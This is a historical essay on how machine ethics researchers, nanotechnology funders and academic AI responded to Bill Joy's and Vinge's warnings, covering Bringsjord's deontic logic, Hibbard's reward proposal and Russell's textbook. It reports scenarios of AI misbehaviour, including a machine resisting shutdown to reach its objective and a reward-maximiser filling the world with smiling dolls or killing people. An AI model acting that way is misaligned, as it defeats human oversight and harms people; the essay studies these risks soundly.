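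Joy did influence this field, as someone to argue against. Its founders cited his call for relinquishment and argued that machine ethics might be a more realistic solution. Their position was reasonable, but it depended on whether machine ethics could deal with the machines Joy had described. Most of the symposium's titles suggest a different problem, how an ordinary robot should behave when its work raises a moral question.

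### Bringsjord's reply to Joy

Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute answered Joy directly in a keynote talk at the symposium. A later version, *Ethical robots* (Bringsjord 2007), appeared online in *AI & Society* and in print the following year. He argued that Joy's case fails on AI and robotics. The future might still be dark, but nobody could know that from Joy's reasoning. He concluded that we should fear how some people may use robots, not the robots themselves. His references include Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec, but not Vinge.

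Bringsjord held that robots have no will of their own, and demonstrated this with a robot called PERI. According to Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, PERI was programmed either to hold a globe, which stood for doing good, or to drop it, which stood for doing evil. Programmers could make PERI surprise them by adding a random factor, but its action would then be the result of chance, not free choice. Sullins replied that upbringing and culture shape people in much the same way, so by this standard people may not be free either.

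Whichever of them is right about free will, a machine can be dangerous without it. Weld and Etzioni's softbot deletes the files even though it only does what its program makes it do. PERI's choice was so simple that its programmers could predict it. A chess program has no more free will than PERI, but nobody can predict its every move by reading its code.

Bringsjord also doubted that machines would ever have minds like ours. In a note, he suggested that fifty years of failure to build a machine that could converse as well as a sharp toddler counted against the idea that minds are computations. Today's language models converse far better than any toddler, so the failures up to 2000 showed only that the task would take more than fifty years. Bringsjord said his case against Joy did not depend on this argument.

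Bringsjord's conclusion about people is stronger, but it is hardly an objection to Joy, who mainly feared what individuals would do with the new technologies and had quoted Kaczynski's warning about a ruthless elite. The two actually disagreed about whether machines could become dangerous without anyone intending it, and the example of PERI proves very little about that.

The article attracted modest attention, with 48 readers among users of Mendeley, a program for organising research papers. Sullins and Simon (2020) used it to ask whether a robot can deserve blame, rather than to discuss Joy. In a student essay, *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, Simon defends Bringsjord by arguing that nobody designs a person's genes the way programmers design a robot.

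### Proving that an action is permissible

In his technical work, Bringsjord was much more worried about robots. In a talk titled *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006), he told the audience that if robots in hospitals, law enforcement and war behaved immorally, "we are killed, or worse." The two positions are compatible if the harm comes from how people program the robots, a concern close to Minsky's fear of careless design.

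In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) cited Joy as an example of a pessimist who thinks nobody can guarantee that robots will behave well. They proposed that people choose an ethical code and translate it into deontic logic, a formal language for saying what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. A robot would then act only if a program could prove the action permissible under the code. If the program could not settle the question, the robot would stop and people would decide.

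Their example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and could turn it off to obtain organs for five other people. A second robot looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save money. Bringsjord and his colleagues used a theorem prover to check whether each of four codes would guarantee that neither robot did harm. A harsh utilitarian code fails because under it the first robot ought to turn off the life support. A kinder code also fails, because it requires the second robot to give the drug on time but does not mention the first robot. Only a code that covers both robots passes.

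The method could therefore reveal a gap in a code before anyone used it. It also addresses Kaczynski's fear that people would come to depend on decisions they could not judge, because each proof would come with an explanation in ordinary English. But an explanation of why an action is permissible doesn't tell people whether it is wise. If a machine understood medicine much better than its overseers, they could check that its treatment plan broke no rule and still not know whether it would work.

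Bringsjord and his colleagues admitted that their logic had problems when people misbehaved, and illustrated the problem with a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In the paradox, Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he will. In fact, he does not perform it. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to.

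This is a serious problem for a robot that acts on proofs, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. If the robot's premises included these four statements, it could also prove that turning off the life support was permissible, so one surgeon's failure could make the guarantee worthless. Other deontic logics avoid the paradox, and Bringsjord's group was trying to adapt them.

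Even with a better logic, a robot's proofs depend on the facts it starts from. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* objects to the approach on these grounds, since a robot with perfect ethical reasoning would still have to turn what it perceives into the terms the reasoner uses. A robot that mistakes a ventilator for an unused machine could prove that switching the ventilator off is harmless.

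Bringsjord trusted proof over testing because a robot may behave well in every trial and then do something terrible in a situation nobody tried. He was right, and this remains one of the main difficulties with today's AI models, whose makers rely heavily on tests because they cannot prove how a large neural network will behave. But his method needs machines that reason from explicit formulas, and the most capable machines turned out not to reason that way.

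The three men concluded that AI researchers should not build robots for life-or-death situations in which nobody can state the governing principles clearly. If researchers ignored this, they wrote, "we would not be surprised if Bill Joy's vision overtakes us." They had set out to show that Joy was too pessimistic, but they ended up proposing a narrow form of relinquishment. It was more practical than Joy's version because it specified what researchers should not build and when they could go ahead.

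### Hibbard's rejected paper

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wrote about the machines that Vinge and Joy had warned of. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard 2005), which he submitted to the 2005 symposium, cited both men. Hibbard accepted Vinge's account of machines designing better machines, but he opposed the kind of ban Joy wanted because he thought dangerous technology would become easier to hide. He called instead for regulation, international treaties and a public movement to demand them.

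The organisers of the 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics rejected Hibbard's paper but invited him to present a poster. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that the symposium had considered Joy's concerns only to rebut them, and that all but one of the papers on implementing ethics relied on logic. Hibbard's account of the reviewing is not impartial, because his own paper had been rejected. The rejection is also weak evidence of hostility to the subject, since papers are rejected for many reasons.

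Hibbard's technical criticism deserved an answer, however. He thought that intelligence came mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward. He expected an intelligent machine to build its own model of the world from experience, and that model could override ethical rules written in logic. He therefore wanted to put ethics into the reward. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train their most capable AI models, so on this point he anticipated later practice better than most of the speakers at the symposium.

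Hibbard proposed to reward machines for people's long-term happiness, giving priority to the least happy. He saw that such a machine might kill people it could not make happy, and suggested preventing this by continuing to count the dead as maximally unhappy. After the first death, though, the least happy person would always be someone the machine could not help, so a machine that considered only the least happy person would rate all actions equally. It would need a further rule to move on to the next least happy person.

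Critics had also told Hibbard that a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness might fill the world with smiling dolls. He dismissed this as absurd, arguing that a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than people do. But the critics' objection also applied to a machine that knew the dolls were not people, since it could go on making them as long as they produced the reward.

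## How nanotechnology researchers and funders responded to Joy

Joy's article came at an awkward time for nanotechnology researchers. In January 2000, President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) that would raise federal spending on the field from $270 million to $495 million in a single year. Two months later, Joy warned the public that nanotechnology could help make people extinct. Within four years, the field's advocates had published safety guidelines, the government had paid for research on nanotechnology's effects on society, and Congress had ordered a study of self-replicating machines. AI researchers did nothing on this scale. Joy deserves only some of the credit for the nanotechnology work, because much of it had begun before his article appeared.

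### Plans made before the article

The White House sent Congress the details of the initiative on 7 February 2000, five weeks before newspapers first reported on Joy's warning. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) divides the money among five kinds of activity, one of which combines research on "ethical, legal, societal implications" with worker training. The budget for this activity would rise from $15 million to $28 million. Most of the appendix about it covers courses, fellowships and other training, so probably much less was intended for studying risks.

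In *Too Little, Too Late?* (2005), Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University trace the idea of paying for such research to the Human Genome Project, which had funded work on its own social consequences for a decade. They also mention a 1999 recommendation from PITAC that the government study the socioeconomic impacts of information technology. Joy co-chaired PITAC at the time, so he may have had a little influence on the initiative's plans before he began writing for *Wired*.

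Joy's article helped make nanotechnology a public issue. Bennett and Sarewitz found 183 mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They think the article may have mattered as much as the launch of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The counts cannot separate their effects, since both came in 2000, and by 2003 Michael Crichton's best-selling novel *Prey* had given journalists another reason to write about swarms of tiny machines.

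### Guidelines for self-replicating machines

Members of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, had also been discussing regulation before Joy's warning, throughout the 1990s, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. In February 1999 Drexler, Merkle and others drafted safety rules at a workshop in Monterey, California. The institute invited Joy to discuss a later draft in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to buy insurance, which he still recommended in 2006. Neil Jacobstein, who led the session, included the suggestion in the version the institute published that June.

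The main rule in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in "a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers could achieve this by making the machines depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, as Merkle proposed at Stanford. They could also set a date for each machine to stop working.

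To stop replicators from evolving, the guidelines also recommend encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. Suppose a blueprint contains a billion bits, and the machine miscopies one bit in a trillion. About one copy in a thousand will contain an error, which makes 68 million faulty copies in a population of 68 billion. Without encryption, if one error in a million makes a machine hardier, about 68 machines will be hardier, and natural selection can begin. With encryption, the faulty copies would not work at all, so none could be an improvement.

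As with Merkle's proposal, an attacker could leave these protections out. The drafters used a similar argument against prohibition, pointing out that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. But people who would ignore a ban would also ignore a guideline, so the case for guidelines has to be that they let responsible researchers keep working and develop defences.

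In April 2000 Freitas published the first quantitative analysis of "gray goo", to work out what those defences would face. Replicators that ate the living world quickly would warm the planet noticeably, because breaking and forming chemical bonds gives off heat. He calculated that machines slow enough to add only about 4°C would take about twenty months to finish, and that faster ones would be easier to detect. He concluded that effective defences were possible but would take considerable effort. Joy still objected to the idea later that year. Freitas had nevertheless taken the scenario seriously enough to quantify it, which none of the laboratory directors who answered Joy did for his robot species.

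### The example of Asilomar

The drafters took their model from biology. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines the following year. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that needed nutrients unavailable outside the laboratory, a safeguard very similar to the artificial "vitamin" in the nanotechnology guidelines.

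Asilomar is a better precedent for relinquishment than the biological weapons treaty that Joy relied on. The biologists stopped specific experiments for a limited time and worked out when they could start again. NIH could also refuse money to scientists who broke the rules. The Foresight Institute notes that even privately funded researchers voluntarily kept submitting their plans for review.

Foresight had no comparable power. The biologists of 1975 could change their laboratory work immediately, but a nanotechnologist who accepted all of Foresight's rules in 2000 would have had nothing to do differently, because nobody had a self-replicating machine to make safe.

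By October 2004 the Foresight Institute was recommending a simpler approach, factories in which tiny machines stay in fixed positions, like robots on an assembly line. A machine taken out of such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket", which makes an accident much less likely. Drexler argued the same year that manufacturers had no need to build machines that could replicate on their own, and said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

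### What the federal workshop made of Joy

In September 2000 the National Science Foundation (NSF) held a two-day workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology. Sarewitz attended and thought it "wide-ranging and ill-focused". According to the introduction to the report, published in 2001, research on society would help people benefit from nanotechnology "sooner, better, and with greater confidence." A more demanding reason, given in another chapter, is to help policymakers make "necessary course corrections".

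The report presents Joy as someone raising an alarm. In *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, Tenner (2001) discusses him together with Drexler and observes that warnings were now coming from leaders of technological change. John Armstrong, formerly chief scientist of IBM, subtitled his chapter "Why the Future Needs Us".

The harshest reply came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In a statement reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he described self-replicating "nanobots" as "an impossible, childish fantasy" and urged the government to go ahead with the initiative. His only chemical argument there was that assembling complex molecules is far more subtle than the dreamers appreciate.

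### Could an assembler work?

Smalley gave his reasons in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Drexler's assemblers were to build things by placing atoms and molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Smalley pictured a machine doing this with tiny fingers. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so the machine would need many fingers to control them all, but the fingers are made of atoms too and would not fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The fingers would also be "sticky", because an atom that bonds to one may not come off.

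Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed the letter and the three that followed. Drexler wrote that assemblers would hold reactive molecules in position and let them react, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell structures that build proteins) already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that nothing built this way could include steel or a silicon crystal.

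Drexler then compared his proposal to a factory, where conveyors would bring molecules together without liquid. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, he argued, because the wrong molecules would never meet. Smalley disagreed, writing that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually not the one you wanted. He thought a mechanical arm could perform very few reactions reliably.

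Smalley was right to ask for that list. Drexler had published designs and calculations but had not built a working assembler, and nobody has built one since. Still, "impossible" was too strong, since bacteria use molecular machinery to copy themselves in water. If Smalley was right about water, assemblers could not make most of what Drexler hoped for. But a replicator could do great harm without being able to make steel, so Smalley's argument from chemistry was a weaker reply to Joy's warning than to Drexler's proposals.

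Both men also had a stake in the initiative. Smalley had campaigned for a national programme for a decade. Baum reports that he thought talk of dangers, of which Joy's article was a leading example, threatened public support. Drexler wanted the programme to work towards assemblers. He warned that false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash and asked for an independent scientific review.

### The Act of 2003

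President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003, two days after the issue date of the magazine that carried the exchange. Congress ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether manufacturing by molecular self-assembly was feasible. It also ordered a separate study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defences.

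Three years after Joy's article, Congress also required the programme to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns and to bring the public into the discussion. These concerns specifically included the use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The requirement applied to the nanotechnology programme, not to AI laboratories.

Joy had some influence here. The background paper for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in April 2003 summarised his argument, and the witnesses included Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the president of Foresight. Bennett and Sarewitz regard the Act's social provisions as a response to the public debate that started around the time of his article.

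Interviews with congressional staff also turned up more ordinary causes. Staff knew the genome project had kept its ethics research separate from its science, and they wanted nanotechnology centres to combine the two. The wording on AI reflected the concerns of one representative. Congress usually passes science bills without a debate or formal vote, so any member who objects can hold one up, and sponsors tend to accept minority requests. Senate staff wanted a national centre for social research partly because they expected the University of South Carolina to win it, and the senior Democrat on their committee was from South Carolina. Joy had made the subject familiar but did not determine what Congress did about it.

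In 2006, the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient manufacturing with molecular machines might become, and it recommended experiments to find out. The council was less dismissive of the idea than Smalley and much less confident in it than Drexler.

### How much the government spent

Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008, but an authorisation only permits spending, so earlier spending is a better guide to priorities. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that in the programme's first four years NSF committed about $10 million of its roughly $750 million in nanotechnology spending to research on social implications. Federal agencies together spent about $2.7 billion, so the social research came to less than 0.4% of the total. The genome project was required by law to spend 5% of its budget on such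 research, and the same share of federal nanotechnology spending would have been $135 million.

Mihail Roco, who led the initiative, gave a much larger figure. In *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (2003), he estimated that the government was spending about $30 million a year on research with educational and societal implications. Much of the difference probably comes from education, which the original budget had also combined with ethics. The smaller figure is more useful for judging the response to Joy, because training more nanotechnologists does not make nanotechnology safer.

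Even small sums attracted researchers. Bennett and Sarewitz found that scholars who study science and society paid almost no attention to nanotechnology in the 1990s and took it up only when federal grants became available, from about 2001. In 2004 NSF invited bids for a national centre at about $2.6 million a year for five years, more in total than it had previously committed to the subject. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* describes the centres it eventually supported at Arizona State and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the smaller groups elsewhere. Bennett and Sarewitz worked at Arizona State and wrote while the competition was under way, so they had an interest in arguing that the government had spent too little. Their figures are still useful, and the finding that the scholarship followed the money does not depend on their view of how much the government should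 have spent.

### Particles instead of replicators

The most serious objection to this programme is that it mostly studied subjects other than the danger Joy had warned about. The early grants that Bennett and Sarewitz describe paid for a history of the scanning probe microscope, analysis of emerging ethical and risk issues, databases, and ways of involving the public, but none was about how to stop a replicator.

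They suspect that scientists dismissed self-replication because, if replicators were possible and could escape control, there would be a strong case for giving up some research, which few scientists would consider. "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible," they write, though they admit that this is speculation.

Self-interest plausibly explains why the critics were so vehement, but scientists with a selfish motive can still be right about chemistry. Some of the doubters also had less to protect. In 2004 the Royal Society in London judged self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators, and by then Drexler himself thought that manufacturers could do without free-living replicators. A stronger form of the objection is that the risk received too little study given what was at stake, since experts disagreed about whether a catastrophe was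 possible and a few more studies like Freitas's would have cost very little.

Meanwhile, fine particles posed a real hazard that researchers could study without an assembler. Cutting a cube one micrometre wide into cubes ten nanometres wide produces a million of them, with a hundred times the total surface area. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a material that is harmless in large pieces may be toxic as a fine powder. In the early 2000s researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of rats and mice and found inflammation and granulomas, which are small clumps of immune cells. Companies were already making such materials, and workers could breathe them in.

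Studying the hazards of nanoparticles was a sensible use of money, whatever one thinks of Joy's warning, and it has so far been more useful than research on replicators would have been. But a finding that nanotubes damage lungs does not help us judge whether a self-copying machine could escape, so officials could not fairly present such work as an answer to Joy.

### What AI did not have

Nanotechnologists had a large new programme that depended on public approval. Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004) reports that policymakers and scientists hoped to anticipate problems and "head off a publicity fiasco". They had recently seen protests against genetically modified crops. The programme had spent $2.7 billion, so $10 million was a cheap precaution. AI researchers had many separate grants for speech, planning and robots, but no single new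 programme that Joy's article could put at risk.

Funding for social research was not enough by itself, however. PITAC had recommended similar work on information technology, and AI researchers could have tried to use that opportunity. But they had no Asilomar of their own to copy, and no equivalent of the NIH rules that scientists had worked under for 25 years. The nanotechnologists could borrow the biologists' methods almost unchanged, including the use of artificial vitamins.

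AI also had no close equivalent to a toxic powder. A toxicologist could test nanotubes on rats with existing equipment and publish the result in an existing journal, without taking a position on gray goo. The nearest case in AI was probably Weld and Etzioni's softbot that deleted irreplaceable files. Researchers could have studied that problem just as readily in 2000, but few people outside the field used softbots, and no company faced protests or lawsuits over them.

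## Why the warnings produced no research agenda in academic AI

Lack of grants is one explanation for why AI researchers did so little about Vinge's and Joy's warnings, and people who lived through the period have offered several others. Most of these explanations are compatible with one another, so the best way to judge them is by how well they explain both why academic AI neglected the subject for more than a decade after Joy's article and why it took the subject up between 2013 and 2016.

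### Reasons for doing nothing

Many researchers thought human-level AI was too far away to matter. Davies, Holland and Dertouzos all gave versions of this reason in 2000, and some scientists held to it much longer. In *Communal Intelligence* (2019), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd put a malign superintelligence centuries away and thought there was plenty of time to prepare. He also repeated Rodney Brooks's view that the worries of the 1940s and 1950s had lapsed because ordinary digital computers improved so quickly that few people bothered with machines modelled on the brain, or with what such machines might do. If Brooks is right, the hardware trend that alarmed Vinge and Joy had also kept their colleagues busy with other things.

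Others blame the field's reputation. *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an essay in *New Scientist* by a researcher with ten years in AI, calls the main reasons "cultural and historical". After several rounds of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they dismissed the question as science fiction when outsiders asked it. The writer, then a newcomer, assumed they had good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says the term "AI" was in disrepute from about 1975 to 1995, when many people preferred labels such as "machine learning". By those dates, the worst was over before Joy wrote, though the term came back into broad use only around 2010.

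It is also hard to find a research problem in either warning. Vinge thought confinement was impractical and that competition would defeat safety rules, while Joy asked people to stop developing the technologies he feared. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's leading textbook, was already interested in the problem of control, but in *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) he recalled that in 1994 he had no good understanding of why people would fail to control intelligent machines. He knew the comparison with gorillas, who might regret that their ancestors had produced humans. But gorillas did not design humans, and the comparison did not suggest anything for a researcher to try.

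There are three other explanations for the lack of a research agenda. Only about a quarter of Joy's article was about AI, so readers may have thought mainly about plagues and nanomachines. The researchers who believed the forecasts, such as Moravec, mostly looked forward to the outcome, and people rarely study how to prevent something they want. Finally, nobody offered posts or grants for this work, whereas grants drew scholars to the social effects of nanotechnology.

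### Chalmers on neglect

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that one might expect AI researchers to be very interested in an intelligence explosion, but that they had not been. Good's paper had made little impression, and later discussion took place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" might have put academics off. He said "perhaps" and gave no evidence, so this is a reasonable guess by an outside observer.

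He also tried to make the idea less speculative by dividing it into premises that a critic could deny one at a time:

1. There will be a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be one more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is, there will soon be one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also excluded cases where something stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue. He set aside Searle's objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acts like a superintelligence will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

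Chalmers agreed with the sceptics about a good deal. He thought the bottleneck was software, as Davies had told Joy, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. But he thought it somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, and considered that ample reason to study it. Believing that human-level AI is far off therefore does not justify neglecting it unless a researcher also has some reason to think that early work would be wasted.

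Several AI researchers replied to him. Awret's list of contributors to the first of two special issues includes Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Drew McDermott, who had warned in 1984 of an AI winter. They were evidently willing to discuss the subject in print when an editor asked them to. But an essay for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* required neither a grant nor a student's time.

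### Russell on denial

Russell gives a less charitable explanation in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article that collects arguments he had read or heard from AI researchers. One, which Bryson made in the 1990s, is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. The most common is that people can always switch a machine off. Russell answers that a sufficiently intelligent machine would try to prevent that even if it had no wish to live, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

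He thinks these arguments fail so obviously that the people who make them cannot have thought seriously about the question, and he suspects tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against attack. His best example is a 2016 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, written by a panel led by Peter Stone, a respected AI researcher. The report said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, but it gave no evidence and appeared during a period of very fast progress.

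Bad arguments are some evidence of denial, but people also argue badly for views they hold on reasonable grounds, especially when questioned about a subject they have never studied. Russell himself had earlier considered two other possibilities, that his colleagues were in a rut or that he was mistaken.

Oren Etzioni's case is harder to interpret. In 1994 he and Weld urged the field to work on making software safe. Two decades later, according to Russell, he accused Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking of Luddism for warning about AI. Tribalism could explain this, if a worry that is acceptable from a colleague feels like an attack from an outsider. An equally good explanation is that he consistently believed researchers should study how to stop software from deleting files, but not the risk of human extinction.

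### What should have ended the neglect

Each explanation implies something different about what it would take for researchers to start work.

| Suspected cause | What should have ended the neglect |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI seemed too distant | Researchers shorten their forecasts |
| Failed forecasts had made the subject disreputable | AI succeeds visibly, or a respected insider takes up the subject |
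| Neither warning posed a workable problem | Someone states one that researchers can test on existing programs |
| AI was a minor part of Joy's article | Someone publishes a warning about AI alone |
| Insiders who believed the forecasts welcomed the outcome | Some of the believers become afraid |
| Nobody offered money or posts | Someone offers them |
| Researchers were defending their field | They stop seeing the warnings as attacks |

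Vinge's essay was entirely about superhuman intelligence, yet AI researchers took even less notice of it than of Joy's article. A lack of focus on AI therefore does not explain why Joy's article produced no research agenda.

### An institute founded by believers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated Vinge's ideas in Hanson's symposium, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring the Singularity about sooner. Within a few years, however, Yudkowsky had decided that a superhuman machine would not discover the right goals by itself, and the institute turned to the problem of giving it safe goals. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and cite both Good and Vinge.

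This history is good evidence for the explanation about believers. A man who expected superhuman machines became afraid of them, and a small research programme followed, though AI had not suddenly improved and no university had offered money. The history also shows that a reader of Vinge could find a question to work on.

It is less clear whether a computer science department could have used that question. The institute's work was mostly philosophical and mathematical, with few experiments on existing programs. Yudkowsky had no degree, and much of his writing appeared on the institute's own website. A hiring committee might have rejected him because the subject was disreputable, but it would also have rejected anyone without refereed results. Donors kept the institute running on less than a million dollars a year for most of its first decade, which was enough for a handful of staff but far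 too little to persuade established researchers to change fields.

### What the textbook taught

Students of AI could read about the danger in their textbook. In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces his interest in what would happen if AI succeeded to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none of them has thought about it. Russell wondered how leading AI researchers would answer if someone asked them what would follow from their own success.

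Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" It raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. By Russell's account, a novel about English professors influenced the section more than Vinge's essay did.

The second edition, from 2003, was much more direct. Its list of AI's possible harms ran from lost jobs to the end of the human race. It quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and Vinge's prediction that the human era would end. Russell and Norvig objected that exponential growth in other technologies had always levelled off. This is a sensible objection to infinite growth, but machines could far surpass people before growth levelled off.

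By the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2009), the discussion of extinction had reached three and a half pages, according to the post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*. It covered three ways a machine might go wrong. A missile-defence system could mistake something harmless for an attack. A machine told to minimise human suffering could conclude that killing everyone was the surest method. A machine that learned could change into something its makers had not intended, which Russell and Norvig considered the most serious case. They discussed Good, Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, but the post does not mention Joy.

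More than a thousand universities used the book, so after 2003 researchers almost certainly knew of the idea. It was also reputable enough to print in a textbook. But the discussion came in chapter 26 of 27, which many courses probably never reached. Earlier chapters taught algorithms that students could program that evening, while these pages gave them nothing comparable. The idea had respectable sponsors and a very large audience but still produced almost no research, which supports the explanation that researchers lacked workable problems.

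### A professor who was sometimes frightened

Benjamin Kuipers, an AI professor known for his work on how programs can reason about space and physical systems, had read both warnings. In an undated reading list, *The End of the World*, he recommended Vinge's essay and Joy's article and told computer scientists that they had a responsibility to know about such threats. He thought the threat was real but was optimistic that solutions existed. He introduced Joy's article as a warning about computer technology, so the plagues it described had not distracted him from AI.

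In *What about the Singularity?* (April 2006), Kuipers explained what frightened him. He imagined that his laboratory completed a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and went off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. If the machine ran a million times as fast as a person, it would have had more than 8,200 years to think by noon on Monday. It might have decided to destroy humanity, or have done so by accident while learning something else.

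He wrote that on some days such possibilities "scare the daylights out of me", but he did not worry much because the machine would more than likely have gone mad from boredom. However, boredom is a feature of human minds, and a machine would have it only if its design produced it. Even if the first machine went mad, the laboratory would presumably change the program and try again, so his reassurance would hold only if every later version went mad too.

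Several of the explanations do not fit Kuipers. He proposed no research, even though he did not dismiss the subject, defend his field against it or welcome the outcome. In his own story, the accident happens only because nobody switched off the computers. A colleague could have taken a research question from this: how to build a program that reliably stops after an hour and cannot remove the limit. Kuipers asked his readers to be informed, and most sympathetic insiders went no further than that.

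### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Etzioni, Milind Tambe and Diana Spears, who had all written early papers on how to stop software agents from doing harm. Spears had published her work on learning agents as Diana Gordon. Barbara Grosz, co-editor of the 1994 report to ARPA, also took part.

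After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel's members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Horvitz and Selman name Kurzweil and attribute much of the alarm to novels and films, but they do not mention Vinge or Joy.

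It gives few reasons for this confidence. The clearest is the pace of research, which AI scientists themselves found "somewhat disappointing". That was true in 2009, but it is weak evidence about the following decade.

Although the panel was sceptical, its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical studies of how likely the different kinds were. A department could have acted on these proposals, but the report came with no money for them.

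The panel responded differently to malicious software. Members imagined viruses that would use AI to study their victims for a long time before striking. Although they knew of no such attack, they recommended that researchers develop defences before criminals tried one. They probably did so because they found these attacks easy to imagine and already had tools, such as intrusion detection, that they could improve.

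Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of talk slides, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. He also explained why AI researchers would have found it hard to follow the biologists' example. The biologists' experiments could have infected the people doing them, and physical precautions reduced the danger. AI researchers faced no immediate danger from their own programs, and the techniques they might want to restrict also had ordinary uses.

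The panel had a one-hour slot in the conference programme of IJCAI (2009) that July. In 2012 an academic book reprinted Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, still as an interim report. A comment printed with it predicted that more and more people would work on the subject, "mostly for happy reasons", so there was no need for lone voices to issue warnings. The number of people working on it soon grew, but many of the newcomers were worried.

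### From 2012 to the open letter

Selman reports that a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds within about five years of the panel. He thinks they did so mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. Many researchers had given up on neural networks before the networks had enough computing power and data, and he says the advance surprised the field. He takes this as support for Moravec's view that progress depends on hardware.

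In 2013, Russell raised his old question at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences. His slides, *The Future of AI*, said that progress was accelerating and that researchers might soon have a roadmap. In them he thanked the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* for funding the panel, so by then an established academic institution was willing to pay for at least a discussion. He writes in *Human Compatible* that he became convinced that year that the subject belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important question facing humanity.

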